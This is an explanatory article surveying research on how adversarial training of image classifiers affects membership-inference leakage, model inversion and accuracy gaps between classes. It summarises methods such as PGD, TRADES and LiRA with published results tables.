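# How adversarial training can increase privacy leakage and accuracy gaps between classes

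## What are adversarial training, membership inference and class gaps?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Small, deliberate changes to an input, even ones a person would not notice, can make the classifier choose the wrong class. Adversarial training trains the classifier on inputs altered in this way. From 2019 on, researchers found that adversarially trained models often leak more about their training data and that their accuracy often varies more from class to class. Researchers measure the leak with an attack called membership inference, and the variation by comparing accuracy figures for each class.

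### Adversarial examples

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each of its ten classes, which include cat, dog, car and ship, has 6,000 images, so lower accuracy on one class can't be due to it having fewer images.

For each image, a neural network outputs ten probabilities that add up to one, and it predicts the class with the largest probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to lower a loss. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, so it is close to zero when that probability is near one and becomes very large as the probability approaches zero.

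An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change. In most image research, the attacker may alter every pixel value by up to ε, and the usual ε on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 of the full range. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. The two can differ widely. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested a CIFAR-10 network that had a standard accuracy of 95.01% and a robust accuracy of zero at an ε of 8/255.

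### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, L the loss and δ the change to the image. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it reduces the loss on the changed images. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no permitted change can make the network misclassify it.

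Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD).

1. Start from the training image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
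3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a value now lies more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, one round is xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y))], where Π is the projection and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image. On CIFAR-10, the researchers took seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Seven such steps could move a value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep it within 8 of the original. The training algorithm then updates the parameters using the perturbed image and its original label instead of the unmodified image. The next time the same image comes up, the attack starts over against the updated network.

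How close PGD gets to the true worst case has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. An isolated, much worse point could still exist, but gradient-based attacks seem unlikely to find it. Training against a weaker attack does not give the same protection. Networks trained on changes made in a single large step along the gradient learned to resist that narrow set of changes but had no resistance to PGD.

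The PGD-trained network reached 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% standard accuracy when trained on unmodified images. The two are usually called the robust model and the standard model, although the "robust" model still misclassifies more than half of the attacked images. Some small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image, even though they could learn the task from unmodified images.

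TRADES and verified defences are two common families of alternatives. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, which keeps the ordinary loss on the unmodified image and adds a weighted penalty for any difference between the outputs on that image and on its perturbed version. Verified defences replace the search for a harmful change with a mathematical upper bound on the loss over all permitted changes. If the answer is correct even at that bound, this proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget.

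TRADES is based on splitting robust error into standard error plus boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie close enough to the border between two classes for an attacker to push them across. Zhang and colleagues use a toy case to show how the two parts can conflict. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label switches every ε. A perfect classifier has a standard error of zero, but every point lies within ε of a switch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a standard error and a robust error of 50%, so its robust error is lower than the perfect classifier's even though it ignores the input.

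### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker guesses whether a given example was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested this attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, using hospital stay records from the Texas Department of State Health Services. Each record listed the patient's diagnoses, causes of injury such as drug misuse, procedures, and details such as age and race. The researchers used a Google service to train a model on 10,000 records to predict a patient's main procedure. Using only queries to the model, they could tell training records from others with over 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

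The attacker in this setting already holds the patient's record, so the harm comes from learning that the record was in the training set, when that fact is itself a secret. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients with one disease to work out the right dose of a medicine. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set then learns that the person has the disease. Useful medical models can also reveal information about people outside the training set, which is a separate risk. For example, a model that links a visible trait to a genetic risk reveals that risk for everyone with the trait, including people whose data nobody collected. Membership inference measures the additional risk to people whose records were used in training.

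Researchers define membership inference as a guessing game, following *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017).

1. A challenger draws a training set from some population of examples and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a random member of the training set; on tails, a fresh example from the same population.
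3. The attacker receives this example with its correct label, and may query the model.
4. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member".

Random guessing is right half the time, so papers often report an attack's inference advantage instead of its raw accuracy. The advantage is twice the difference between the attack's accuracy and 50%. Song and colleagues' attack on one robust CIFAR-10 model was 75.67% accurate, which gives an inference advantage of 51.34%. The advantage also equals the attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it correctly flags) minus its false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags).

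The attacker can beat chance because models tend to do better on their training data than on new data. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy on unmodified inputs, and the robust generalisation gap is the same difference on adversarial inputs. The simplest membership attack guesses "member" whenever the model classifies an example correctly, and Yeom and colleagues proved that its inference advantage is exactly the generalisation gap. If a model has 100% accuracy on its training images and 92% on new ones, the attack flags all the members and 92% of the non-members, for an advantage of 8% and an accuracy of 54%. A large gap therefore guarantees a leak, but a model with a small gap can leak too. Yeom and colleagues also showed that a training algorithm can be modified to reveal membership nearly perfectly to an attacker who holds a secret key, while generalising almost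 as well as the original.

Better attacks use the probabilities in the model's output. In the confidence-threshold attack, the attacker guesses "member" if the model gives the correct label a probability above some cut-off. Thresholding the loss is equivalent, since the loss is a function of that probability. Song and colleagues measured the worst case for this attack by choosing the cut-off that gave the highest attack accuracy. A real attacker does not know the training set, so they have to find a cut-off some other way.

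Attackers usually learn to identify members by training shadow models, which imitate the target. Shokri and colleagues trained up to 100 of them on data similar to the target's. They knew which examples each shadow model had been trained on, so they could label its outputs "in" or "out" and train a second classifier to tell the two apart. They then applied that classifier to the target's outputs. The attacker does not need real data. Against a Google-trained model of shopping habits, the attack reached 90% accuracy with shadow models trained entirely on synthetic records.

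### Why average attack accuracy misleads

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) use two hypothetical attacks to argue against measuring privacy by average accuracy. The first always correctly determines whether users in a known 0.1% were in the training data, and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, even though the first seriously violates the privacy of one user in a thousand and the second is practically useless.

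The same thing happens with real attacks. Carlini and colleagues ran the loss-threshold attack on a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy, and it was right about 60% of the time. On the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack should most reliably identify as members, it was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing. On the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right. Nearly all of its advantage over guessing came from recognising images that were *not* in the training set, which harms no one.

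One recommended measure of a membership inference attack is its true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, for example 0.1%. This is the share of members the attack identifies when it may wrongly label only one in a thousand non-members as members. The loss-threshold attack scores zero on this measure.

A membership inference attack that uses one loss cut-off for all images fails because loss also depends on how typical an image is. A typical picture of a ship gets a low loss whether or not it was in the training data, while an odd picture may get a fairly high loss even when it was. The difference an example's presence in the training data made to the model reveals its membership, and this is close to what researchers mean by memorisation. One standard memorisation score is the probability that a model labels an example correctly when the example is in the training set, minus the same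 probability when it is left out. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared seven attacks with such scores on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. It found that several widely used attacks were worse at finding strongly memorised examples, whose privacy is most at risk, than weakly memorised ones.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues built to fix this, judges each example on its own scale. The attacker trains many shadow models, typically 256, half of them with the target example in their training data and half without. The attacker records the probability p that each model gives the correct label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker then fits one curve to the "in" models and another to the "out" models, queries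 the real model, and divides the height of the "in" curve at the observed value by the height of the "out" curve. If the ratio is high, the attacker classifies the example as a member. LiRA uses this ratio because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics which shows that a likelihood-ratio test finds the most true positives at any fixed false-positive rate. The lemma applies to the exact distributions, which LiRA only estimates. A version that needs less compute trains no models on the target example and tests only whether the observed confidence is surprisingly high for a non-member.

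On CIFAR-10, LiRA found 8.4% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the loss threshold found none. Their average accuracies are much closer, at 63.8% for LiRA and 59.4% for the loss threshold, so LiRA would look like a small improvement if we compared only those.

Newer attacks are stronger. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that first decides membership for the examples with the clearest evidence, then trains new shadow models using those guesses. On a dataset of handwritten digits, this raised LiRA's true-positive rate more than fivefold at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains models to copy the target's outputs. It beat every attack in the paper's comparison and used less than 5% of the computation required by the previous best. A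 single LiRA run on CIFAR-10 can take about six days on one high-end chip.

### Class gaps

A class gap is the difference in standard or robust accuracy between a model's best and worst classes. Worst-class accuracy is the model's accuracy on its worst class. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a standard CIFAR-10 model that misclassified 11.3% of the cats and 1.8% of the cars, its highest and lowest error rates. Its standard class gap was therefore 9.5 points, and its worst-class accuracy was 88.7%. Cats and dogs are hard classes, on which even a standard model makes more errors than average.

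Average accuracy can obscure such differences. With ten classes of equal size, a model can lose 30 points on one class while its average drops by 3. The class gap can also be misleading. Under attack at 8/255, the standard model of Xu and colleagues misclassified every image in every class, so its robust class gap was zero. The failure is visible in its worst-class accuracy, which was also zero.

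Papers on this subject usually call unequal accuracy between classes "unfairness", although the classes are usually not groups of people. Xu and colleagues coined "robust fairness" for a model whose error rates, with and without an attack, are about the same for every class. They took the idea from research on whether systems work equally well for different groups of people, and they warn that a robust face-identification system might protect some ethnic communities less than others, but their CIFAR-10 experiments compare cats with cars. Most later papers also use "fairness" to refer to classes, including *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023), which describes the problem as a disparity between them. A smaller number of papers compare groups of people. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) uses census, criminal-justice, credit and face data, and gives separate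 error figures for white and black people.

A label class is something the model predicts, whereas a demographic group describes the person behind the input. A model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year has two classes. It could be equally accurate on both and still make most of its mistakes on black people. Classes and demographic groups overlap only when the classes are themselves people or groups of people. The Yale Face collection, which Song and colleagues also used, has one class for each of its 38 people, so a class gap there means that the system recognises one person less reliably than another.

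## Do adversarially trained models reveal more about their training data?

Adversarially trained models reveal more about their training data in most comparisons. How much more depends on the defence, the dataset and the attack. Much of the evidence on membership inference comes from a 2019 paper by Song and colleagues and a later re-test by Li and colleagues with a stronger attack. Fewer papers cover attacks that reconstruct training images, and their results are harder to interpret.

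### Six defences and three attacks

Song and colleagues tested three empirical and three verified defences. The empirical defences are PGD adversarial training, TRADES and distributional adversarial training, which all train the model on inputs with harmful changes found by a search. Distributional adversarial training replaces PGD's hard limit on the size of a change with a penalty that grows with the change's size.

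The verified defences differ in how they compute an upper bound on the loss. Interval bound propagation starts from the range of values each pixel could take and works out, layer by layer, the range each output could take. Abstract interpretation works the same way but allows more complicated shapes than ranges. The duality-based method replaces the attacker's problem of maximising the loss with an easier problem whose answer is never lower than the true maximum.

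The researchers used the Yale Face, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. From Yale Face, they used 1,900 photographs of 38 people under varied lighting for training and 514 for testing. Fashion-MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They set ε to 8/255 on Yale Face and CIFAR-10, and to 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST. None of the verified defences scaled to the large network they used for CIFAR-10, so they tested only the empirical defences on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

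All three attacks are versions of the confidence-threshold attack. They differ in which input the model's confidence belongs to:

- **Original-image attack:** the attacker queries the model with the unmodified image.
- **Perturbed-image attack:** the attacker runs PGD on the image first, then uses the model's output on the altered version.
- **Worst-case attack:** the attacker uses the verification method to compute a floor that the probability cannot fall below under any permitted change. This only works on models with a verified defence.

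The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for each attack, where random guessing would score 50.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, perturbed | Yale Face, original | Yale Face, perturbed | Yale Face, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.43 | 50.86 | 55.85 | 54.27 | – |
| PGD | 74.89 | 75.67 | 61.69 | 68.83 | – |
| Distributional | 67.16 | 64.24 | 62.23 | 64.07 | – |
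| TRADES | 61.18 | 67.08 | 58.06 | 65.59 | – |
| Duality-based | – | – | 55.90 | 60.40 | 64.48 |
| Abstract interpretation | – | – | 65.11 | 65.64 | 67.05 |
| Interval bounds | – | – | 60.45 | 66.28 | 76.05 |

On CIFAR-10, the best attack was right 57.43% of the time against the standard model and 75.67% of the time against the PGD-trained one. The inference advantage therefore rose about 3.5-fold, from 14.86% to 51.34%. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD training doubled the advantage from 14.24% to 28.98%, but the verified defences did not raise it. The largest relative increase was on Yale Face, from 11.70% for the standard model to 52.10% for the one trained with interval bounds, which is the source of the "4.5 times" figure in the paper's abstract.

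That figure compares the best attack on each model, and those are two different attacks. If the attacker uses the original-image attack on both, the attacker's advantage is 20.9% on the interval-bound model, less than twice that on the standard model. Comparing the best attacks is reasonable, since a real attacker would use whatever works. But the worst-case attack requires a copy of the model and knowledge of both ε and the verification method, so someone who can only send images to the model and read its answers would gain less.

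The PGD-trained face model may be the more worrying case, because its ordinary accuracy figures look fine. It classified 99.89% of its training photographs and 96.69% of its test photographs correctly. With a generalisation gap of only 3.2 points, the simplest attack, which guesses "member" when the model is right, is just 51.6% accurate. The perturbed-image attack was right 68.83% of the time, so checking only the generalisation gap would miss most of the leak.

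### Why perturbing the image helps the attacker

Perturbing the image makes the membership inference attack stronger against most robust models and weaker against standard ones. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained model still classified 96.08% of its training images correctly after perturbation, but only 46.61% of the test images. Its confidence therefore stays high on most members but drops sharply on about half of the non-members, which makes the two groups easier to distinguish. An attacker who ignored confidence and guessed "member" whenever the model classified the perturbed image correctly would have an inference advantage of 49.47%, close to the 51.34% from the best confidence cut-off.

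The standard model has a robust accuracy of zero on both training and test images. Perturbing the images sharply lowers its confidence on members and non-members alike, which removes the small difference between them. The attack's accuracy drops from 57.43% to 50.86%, barely better than guessing.

The original-image attack worked better on only one robust model, the CIFAR-10 model with distributional training, and this exception fits the explanation. The model classified only 40.56% of its training images correctly when they were adversarially perturbed, so perturbing an image usually lowered its confidence even if the image was a member of the training set.

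The original-image attack also does well on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, at 74.89%. Song and colleagues found that test images the model misclassifies after adversarial perturbation tend to have a high loss even without it. The model's ordinary outputs therefore partly reveal its poor robustness on new images, and an attacker can use this without computing adversarial examples.

An attacker can better tell whether an image was in the training set by perturbing it several times. In a test on CIFAR-10, the researchers made nine altered versions of each image, each pushed towards a different wrong class, and trained a small network to recognise training images from the model's nine outputs. This attack beat the others in all ten classes. The nine perturbations together measure how close the image is to the border with every other class, rather than with just one.

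All these figures use the best possible cut-off for the attacker, so a real attacker would probably do somewhat worse. Not knowing ε is a smaller obstacle, because a rough guess is good enough. On Yale Face, the perturbed-image attack worked best with an ε of 9/255 against the PGD-trained model and 10/255 against the other two empirical defences, even though all three had trained with 8/255.

Two further experiments extended the result to data other than images and to another defence. In the first, a small network classified recordings from smartphone motion sensors into six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. PGD training raised the inference advantage from 10.72% to 20.26%. The second tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network, a technique borrowed from differential privacy. On CIFAR-10, the original-image attack was right 64.43% of the time against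 the defended model and 55.85% of the time against the standard one. The noise doesn't help privacy here because it limits how much a small change to the input can affect the output, whereas differential privacy limits how much a training example can affect the model.

### An earlier result on verified defences

Earlier in 2019, the same three researchers had reached a different conclusion about verified defences. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Adversarially Robust Deep Learning Models*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found that PGD adversarial training made membership inference easier, but the duality-based defence did not.

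According to the slides that Song and colleagues prepared for this workshop paper, PGD training raised the attack's accuracy from 57.37% to 74.86% on CIFAR-10, and from 56.79% to 64.30% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The duality-based defence lowered it from 54.37% to 51.11% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.85% to 51.00% on SVHN.

Verification does not by itself protect privacy. On CIFAR-10, the model with the verified defence classified 68.57% of its training images and 66.33% of its test images correctly. It revealed little about its training set because it had learned little from it, and its test accuracy was 19 points below that of the standard model. On the much smaller Yale Face collection, a model with the same type of defence could fit the training data closely. In the later paper, the best attack on that model was right 64.48% of the time, compared with 55.85% for the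 standard model.

The slides also give precision and recall, which the later paper leaves out. Against the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, the attack found 90% of the members, but about 31% of the images it flagged were not members. This works out to a false-positive rate of about 40%. An attack with that error rate would be weak evidence that a particular hospital patient's record was in a model's training data.

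### A re-test with a stronger attack

Attacks that use a single cut-off for all images mostly catch easy examples and miss the strongly memorised ones. Li and colleagues therefore suspected that studies based on such attacks, including Song and colleagues' study, were misleading.

On standard CIFAR-100 models, an attack that thresholds the model's highest probability found 0.08% of the training examples at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while LiRA found 25.71% at the same rate.

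If the 2019 attacks mostly succeeded on easy examples, adversarial training might have raised the attacks' accuracy without putting anyone at much greater risk. To find out, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with LiRA. For each training method, they trained 128 networks, each on a random half of 60,000 images, so that each image was used to train 64 of them. Ten of the networks were targets, and for each target the other 127 served as shadow models. This setup helps the attacker a lot, because the attacker knows the training method and has plenty of images from the same source as the target's.

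The study covered PGD training, TRADES, and versions of both with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). AWP makes harmful changes to both the images and the network's parameters during training. This steers training towards parameters that still give a low loss when shifted slightly. In the table, "robust" is the robust accuracy at an ε of 8/255, and "found" is the percentage of members that LiRA identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

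| Training method | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, found | CIFAR-100, robust | CIFAR-100, found | SVHN, robust | SVHN, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 8.20 | 0.0 | 34.17 | 0.0 | 5.27 |
| PGD | 38.8 | 23.78 | 16.9 | 68.63 | 45.2 | 10.55 |
| TRADES | 45.2 | 17.88 | 19.7 | 60.23 | 47.4 | 10.31 |
| PGD with AWP | 45.9 | 10.58 | 23.9 | 39.92 | 43.7 | 8.85 |
| TRADES with AWP | 48.8 | 12.43 | 23.3 | 57.51 | 46.2 | 8.54 |

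The main finding from 2019 still held. LiRA found almost three times as many members on CIFAR-10 with PGD training as with standard training, and twice as many on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. At the much stricter false-positive rate of 0.001%, it found 10.52% of the CIFAR-10 members, up from 2.45%. On CIFAR-100 the share rose from 17.24% to 47.85%, so an attacker could identify nearly half of the training set while mistaking about one non-member in 100,000 for a member. The researchers warn that results at this false-positive rate vary a lot from model to model, but the increases are much larger than that variation.

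The paper reports that adversarial training makes a model memorise more examples and leak more than standard training does. It also claims that, among adversarially trained models, the more robust model need not be the leakier one. The abstract mentions only the second claim, stating that "stronger adversarial robustness does not make the model more susceptible to privacy attacks". This is easy to misread as saying that adversarial training does not increase leakage.

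The AWP results support the narrower claim that robustness and leakage *need not* rise together. On CIFAR-100, adding AWP to PGD training raised robust accuracy from 16.9% to 23.9% and standard accuracy from 51.3% to 54.4%, while the share of members that LiRA found fell from 68.63% to 39.92%. CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. On SVHN, AWP reduced leakage but also slightly lowered robust accuracy, although the paper describes the AWP models as more robust in general. The two CIFAR datasets are enough to support the claim, which does not require the pattern to hold on every dataset. However, when the researchers kept the method fixed and trained with a larger ε, leakage tended to rise, so a developer cannot assume that a model can be made more robust without leaking more.

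AWP is also nearly an exception to the broader claim, since it increases leakage over standard training only slightly and, by some measures, not at all. On CIFAR-10, LiRA found 10.58% of the training members for PGD models with AWP and 8.20% for standard models, a difference smaller than the 3.48-point standard deviation across the ten AWP targets. On CIFAR-100 at the stricter false-positive rate, the shares were 17.34% with AWP and 17.24% with standard training.

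The measured increase also depends on the attack. Li and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a simpler attack that corrects each image's score for how difficult the image is. It identified 7.15% of the standard models' members and 15.42% of the PGD-trained models' members. For TRADES and the two AWP versions, it identified between 7.32% and 7.54%, hardly more than for the standard models. The researchers describe these trends as in line with LiRA's, but that is only clearly true for PGD. The simpler attack is weaker than LiRA and may miss leaks that exist. LiRA may miss some too, so its figures are minimums, and attacks published since then are stronger.

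Image models normally train on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each picture. In the same study, standard CIFAR-10 models trained without this step were 82.9% accurate, about the same as the PGD-trained models at 82.2%. LiRA found 20.35% of the standard models' members, so PGD training exposed slightly more members than skipping this routine step did. Low accuracy alone can't explain the leakage, because the PGD models with AWP were about as accurate as either group and leaked roughly half as much.

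Adversarial training adds privacy risk mainly for typical images, which standard training leaves fairly safe. Li and colleagues compared memorisation scores for 5,000 CIFAR-100 images and found that they were generally higher with PGD training. For a picture of a raccoon that standard models barely memorise, the confidence of standard models that had trained on it overlapped heavily with that of models that had not. Adversarial training separated the two sets of confidence values. They were already well separated for a strongly memorised picture of a camel, so adversarial training made little difference there. The added leakage on typical images is still real, because LiRA calibrates its test separately for each image.

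### Reconstructing training images

In model inversion, an attacker who has only the model tries to recover what its training data looked like, whereas in membership inference the attacker already has the example. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues argued in *Robust or Private?* (2019) that adversarial training makes model inversion much easier. They attacked three CIFAR-10 models, two standard and one robust.

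Their basic attack is similar to PGD, except that it starts from a plain grey image and has no limit ε. The attacker picks a class, then in each round computes how each pixel affects the model's output for that class and adjusts all the pixels to raise that output. With "bird" as the class, one of the standard models labelled the image a bird after 3 rounds, before it looked like one. The robust model took 1,136 rounds, and by then the image resembled a bird. A standard model has adversarial examples near almost any starting point, and the search stops at one of them. Adversarial training removes many of these examples, so the attacker has to produce something closer to a real bird.

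This also means a standard model can look more private than it is. The researchers tried a second attack, which starts with a blurred image and adds detail later, avoiding many of the adversarial examples. It greatly improved the reconstructions from the standard models but not those from the robust model, where there were fewer adversarial examples to avoid.

The evidence in this paper is mostly visual and rests on one robust model. The researchers also measured the distance between each reconstruction and the training image most similar to it by the attacked model's own measure. The average distance was 82.4 for the robust model and 97.1 and 132.5 for the standard ones. But this way of choosing the nearest image isn't very reliable. One standard model gave its reconstructions an average similarity of 0.99 to real training images, even though they looked worse than the robust model's. The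 researchers took this as a sign that the model could not distinguish between images of the same class.

What such a picture reveals depends on the class. The reconstructed planes had blue skies behind them and the boats had water, because most training images of those classes do. A picture of a typical bird harms nobody, but in a face-recognition model each class is one person, so a typical image of the class shows that person's face. More recent work on inversion has concentrated on face recognition.

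Attackers now search with an image generator trained on other people's faces, which keeps every candidate looking like a face. Researchers score the result by checking whether a separate recognition network identifies the right person. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) used this method on models of several hundred celebrities. Across three defences against inversion, it found that the better a defence prevented reconstruction, the easier the model was to fool with adversarial examples. A regression on standard and robust accuracy predicted the reconstruction rates closely, with an R² of about 0.95.

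To test whether the link was causal, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. They slightly altered a photograph of one person so that the model identified it as someone else, then trained the model to give that other person's name. This rewards the model for relying on faint patterns that people cannot see. They trained ten networks and applied this treatment to half of them. The reconstruction rate was 84% for the untreated networks and 6.5% for the treated ones. This is good evidence that removing robustness blocks these attacks, but it does not show that adding robustness to an ordinary model makes them more successful.

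The same paper shows that model inversion and membership inference measure different kinds of leak. Torp and colleagues shuffled the names on the training photographs, so that a network could only memorise them. The network labelled 99.6% of the training photographs correctly and almost none of the test photographs. A generalisation gap that large makes membership inference nearly perfect, yet inversion failed completely. They also trained a network on photographs with 97.8% of the pixels deleted. The attacker still recovered recognisable faces 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for an ordinary network of similar accuracy. Inversion recovers what the model uses to recognise a class, even if the model memorised no single photograph. Evidence about one kind of leak is therefore weak evidence about the other.

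*Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) had already compared standard classifiers with adversarially trained ones. It reports that leakage may increase as the training ε grows. Its attack relies on adversarial examples, which adversarial training makes harder to find, and this may counteract any increase in leakage.

The most direct test, from October 2026, is in Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They ran the face attack on an undefended model and on two adversarially trained models, with an ε of 0.01 and 0.031 (about 8/255). When they scored the reconstructions with the usual recognition network, adversarial training seemed to *protect* the training data. The network identified the right person in 82.3% of the reconstructions from the undefended model, 67.6% of those from the model with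 ε = 0.01, and 43.0% of those from the model with ε = 0.031.

The researchers then tested the same pictures with an adversarially trained judge, and the order reversed. It recognised 46.3% of the undefended model's reconstructions and 93.4% and 90.1% of those from the two robust models. On a second set of celebrity faces, the robust judge again recognised far more of the robust models' reconstructions.

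Neither scoring network is neutral, since a network probably recognises faces more easily when they are built from the kind of features it uses itself. Smith and colleagues do not treat either score as the truth. They also measure the distance between each reconstruction and the person's real photographs, using a third network's representation of the images. On the first set of faces, the model with the smaller ε gave the closest match, followed by the undefended model and then the model with the larger ε. When the attacker also adjusted the search settings, the undefended model gave the closest match. These results therefore do not settle whether adversarial training makes faces easier to reconstruct. The harm is that somebody recognises the face, so a test with human viewers would measure it more directly than any of the three networks.

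Improving the search, with a different loss and steps ten times as large, also increased the scores. The usual judge's recognition rate rose from 82.3% to 96.9% for the undefended model and from 43.0% to 63.2% for the model with the larger ε. Some of the privacy that adversarial training had seemed to provide was due to the attacker's poor choice of settings.

Attackers who can observe training can also try to recover the training data. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by computing updates from their own data and sending only those updates to a central server. Anyone who sees an update can try to reconstruct the images used to compute it, though this becomes harder as the device combines more images into one update. *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (2022) describes an attack designed for adversarially trained models. The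 attack accurately reconstructed the devices' training images from batches of up to 256. It requires more access than model inversion, but it recovers the actual training images rather than a likeness of the class.

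## Why does adversarial training leak membership, and when does it not?

Adversarial training makes a model's predictions stable when its training images are slightly perturbed. The predictions are much less stable for new images, and an attacker can use this difference to tell which images were in the training set. The leak can disappear when the model cannot fit its perturbed training images, and it may also shrink when the training set is very small.

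### Stability that does not carry over to new images

Developers use adversarial training to protect a model on unseen images, but it can lower the worst-case loss only on the training images. It fits the correct label at every point within ε of each training image, rather than only at the image itself as standard training does, so each image shapes the model's output over a larger region. Song and colleagues argue that this increases the influence of individual training images, which makes them easier to identify as training data.

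Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 96% on the training images and 47% on the test images, a robust generalisation gap of 49 points. Its ordinary generalisation gap was only 13 points.

The robust gap may be larger because robustness takes more data to learn than accuracy does. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) analyses a problem with two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. In this setting, a single training example can be enough for low standard error, but low robust error takes significantly more. If photographs behave similarly, 50,000 images could be enough for a classifier to learn to recognise most cats, but too few for it to recognise them when the images are adversarially perturbed.

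Two models can be equally robust on new images while one leaks less membership information. Song and colleagues' TRADES and PGD models had almost the same robust accuracy on the test images, 46.50% and 46.61%, but the TRADES model leaked less. Its robust accuracy on the training images was only 76.06%. The PGD model fitted its perturbed training images much more closely, which made them easier to identify as training data but added almost no robustness on new images.

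Song and colleagues therefore see no direct conflict between privacy and robustness, and they leave open whether future defences will also leak. They suggest that part of the problem may come from defining a small change as one that stays within a fixed limit at each pixel. Two images can look alike to a person but be far apart by this measure, or be close by this measure but show different things.

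### Four experiments on CIFAR-10

If adversarial training increases each image's influence, removing an image should affect a robust model more than a standard one. Song and colleagues removed ten training images, one from each class, retrained the network, and measured how much its confidence on each removed image changed. They did this six times, for 60 images in all. The changes were larger for the robust model.

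Sixty images out of 50,000 is a small sample. Two networks trained on identical data also differ by chance, so retraining once per image can't separate the effect of removing it from random variation. But Li and colleagues' later comparison of memorisation scores for 5,000 images supported the same conclusion.

Song and colleagues ran two further experiments, varying the share of training images they perturbed in the first and ε in the second. The table gives robust accuracy at the ε used in training (8/255 for the standard model). The last column gives the better result from the original-image and perturbed-image attacks. All figures are percentages.

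| Share perturbed | ε | Standard accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training | Robust accuracy, test | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.01 | 0 | 0 | 57.43 |
| Half | 8/255 | 87.78 | 75.85 | 43.23 | 67.20 |
| Three quarters | 8/255 | 86.68 | 88.34 | 45.66 | 72.22 |
| All | 8/255 | 87.25 | 96.08 | 46.61 | 75.67 |
| All | 4/255 | 91.19 | 99.89 | 70.03 | 72.43 |
| All | 2/255 | 93.74 | 99.99 | 82.20 | 66.54 |

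Attack accuracy rose each time the researchers perturbed a larger share of the training set. Going from half the set to all of it added a lot of leakage but raised robust accuracy on the test images by only 3.4 points. The robust generalisation gap grew from 33 to 49 points, because robust accuracy rose much more on the training images than on the test images. The ordinary generalisation gap stayed between 12 and 14 points, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the added leakage.

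These attack accuracies are averages over all training images. Comparing the perturbed and unperturbed images within one model would better test whether perturbing an image exposes that image in particular or makes the whole training set easier to identify.

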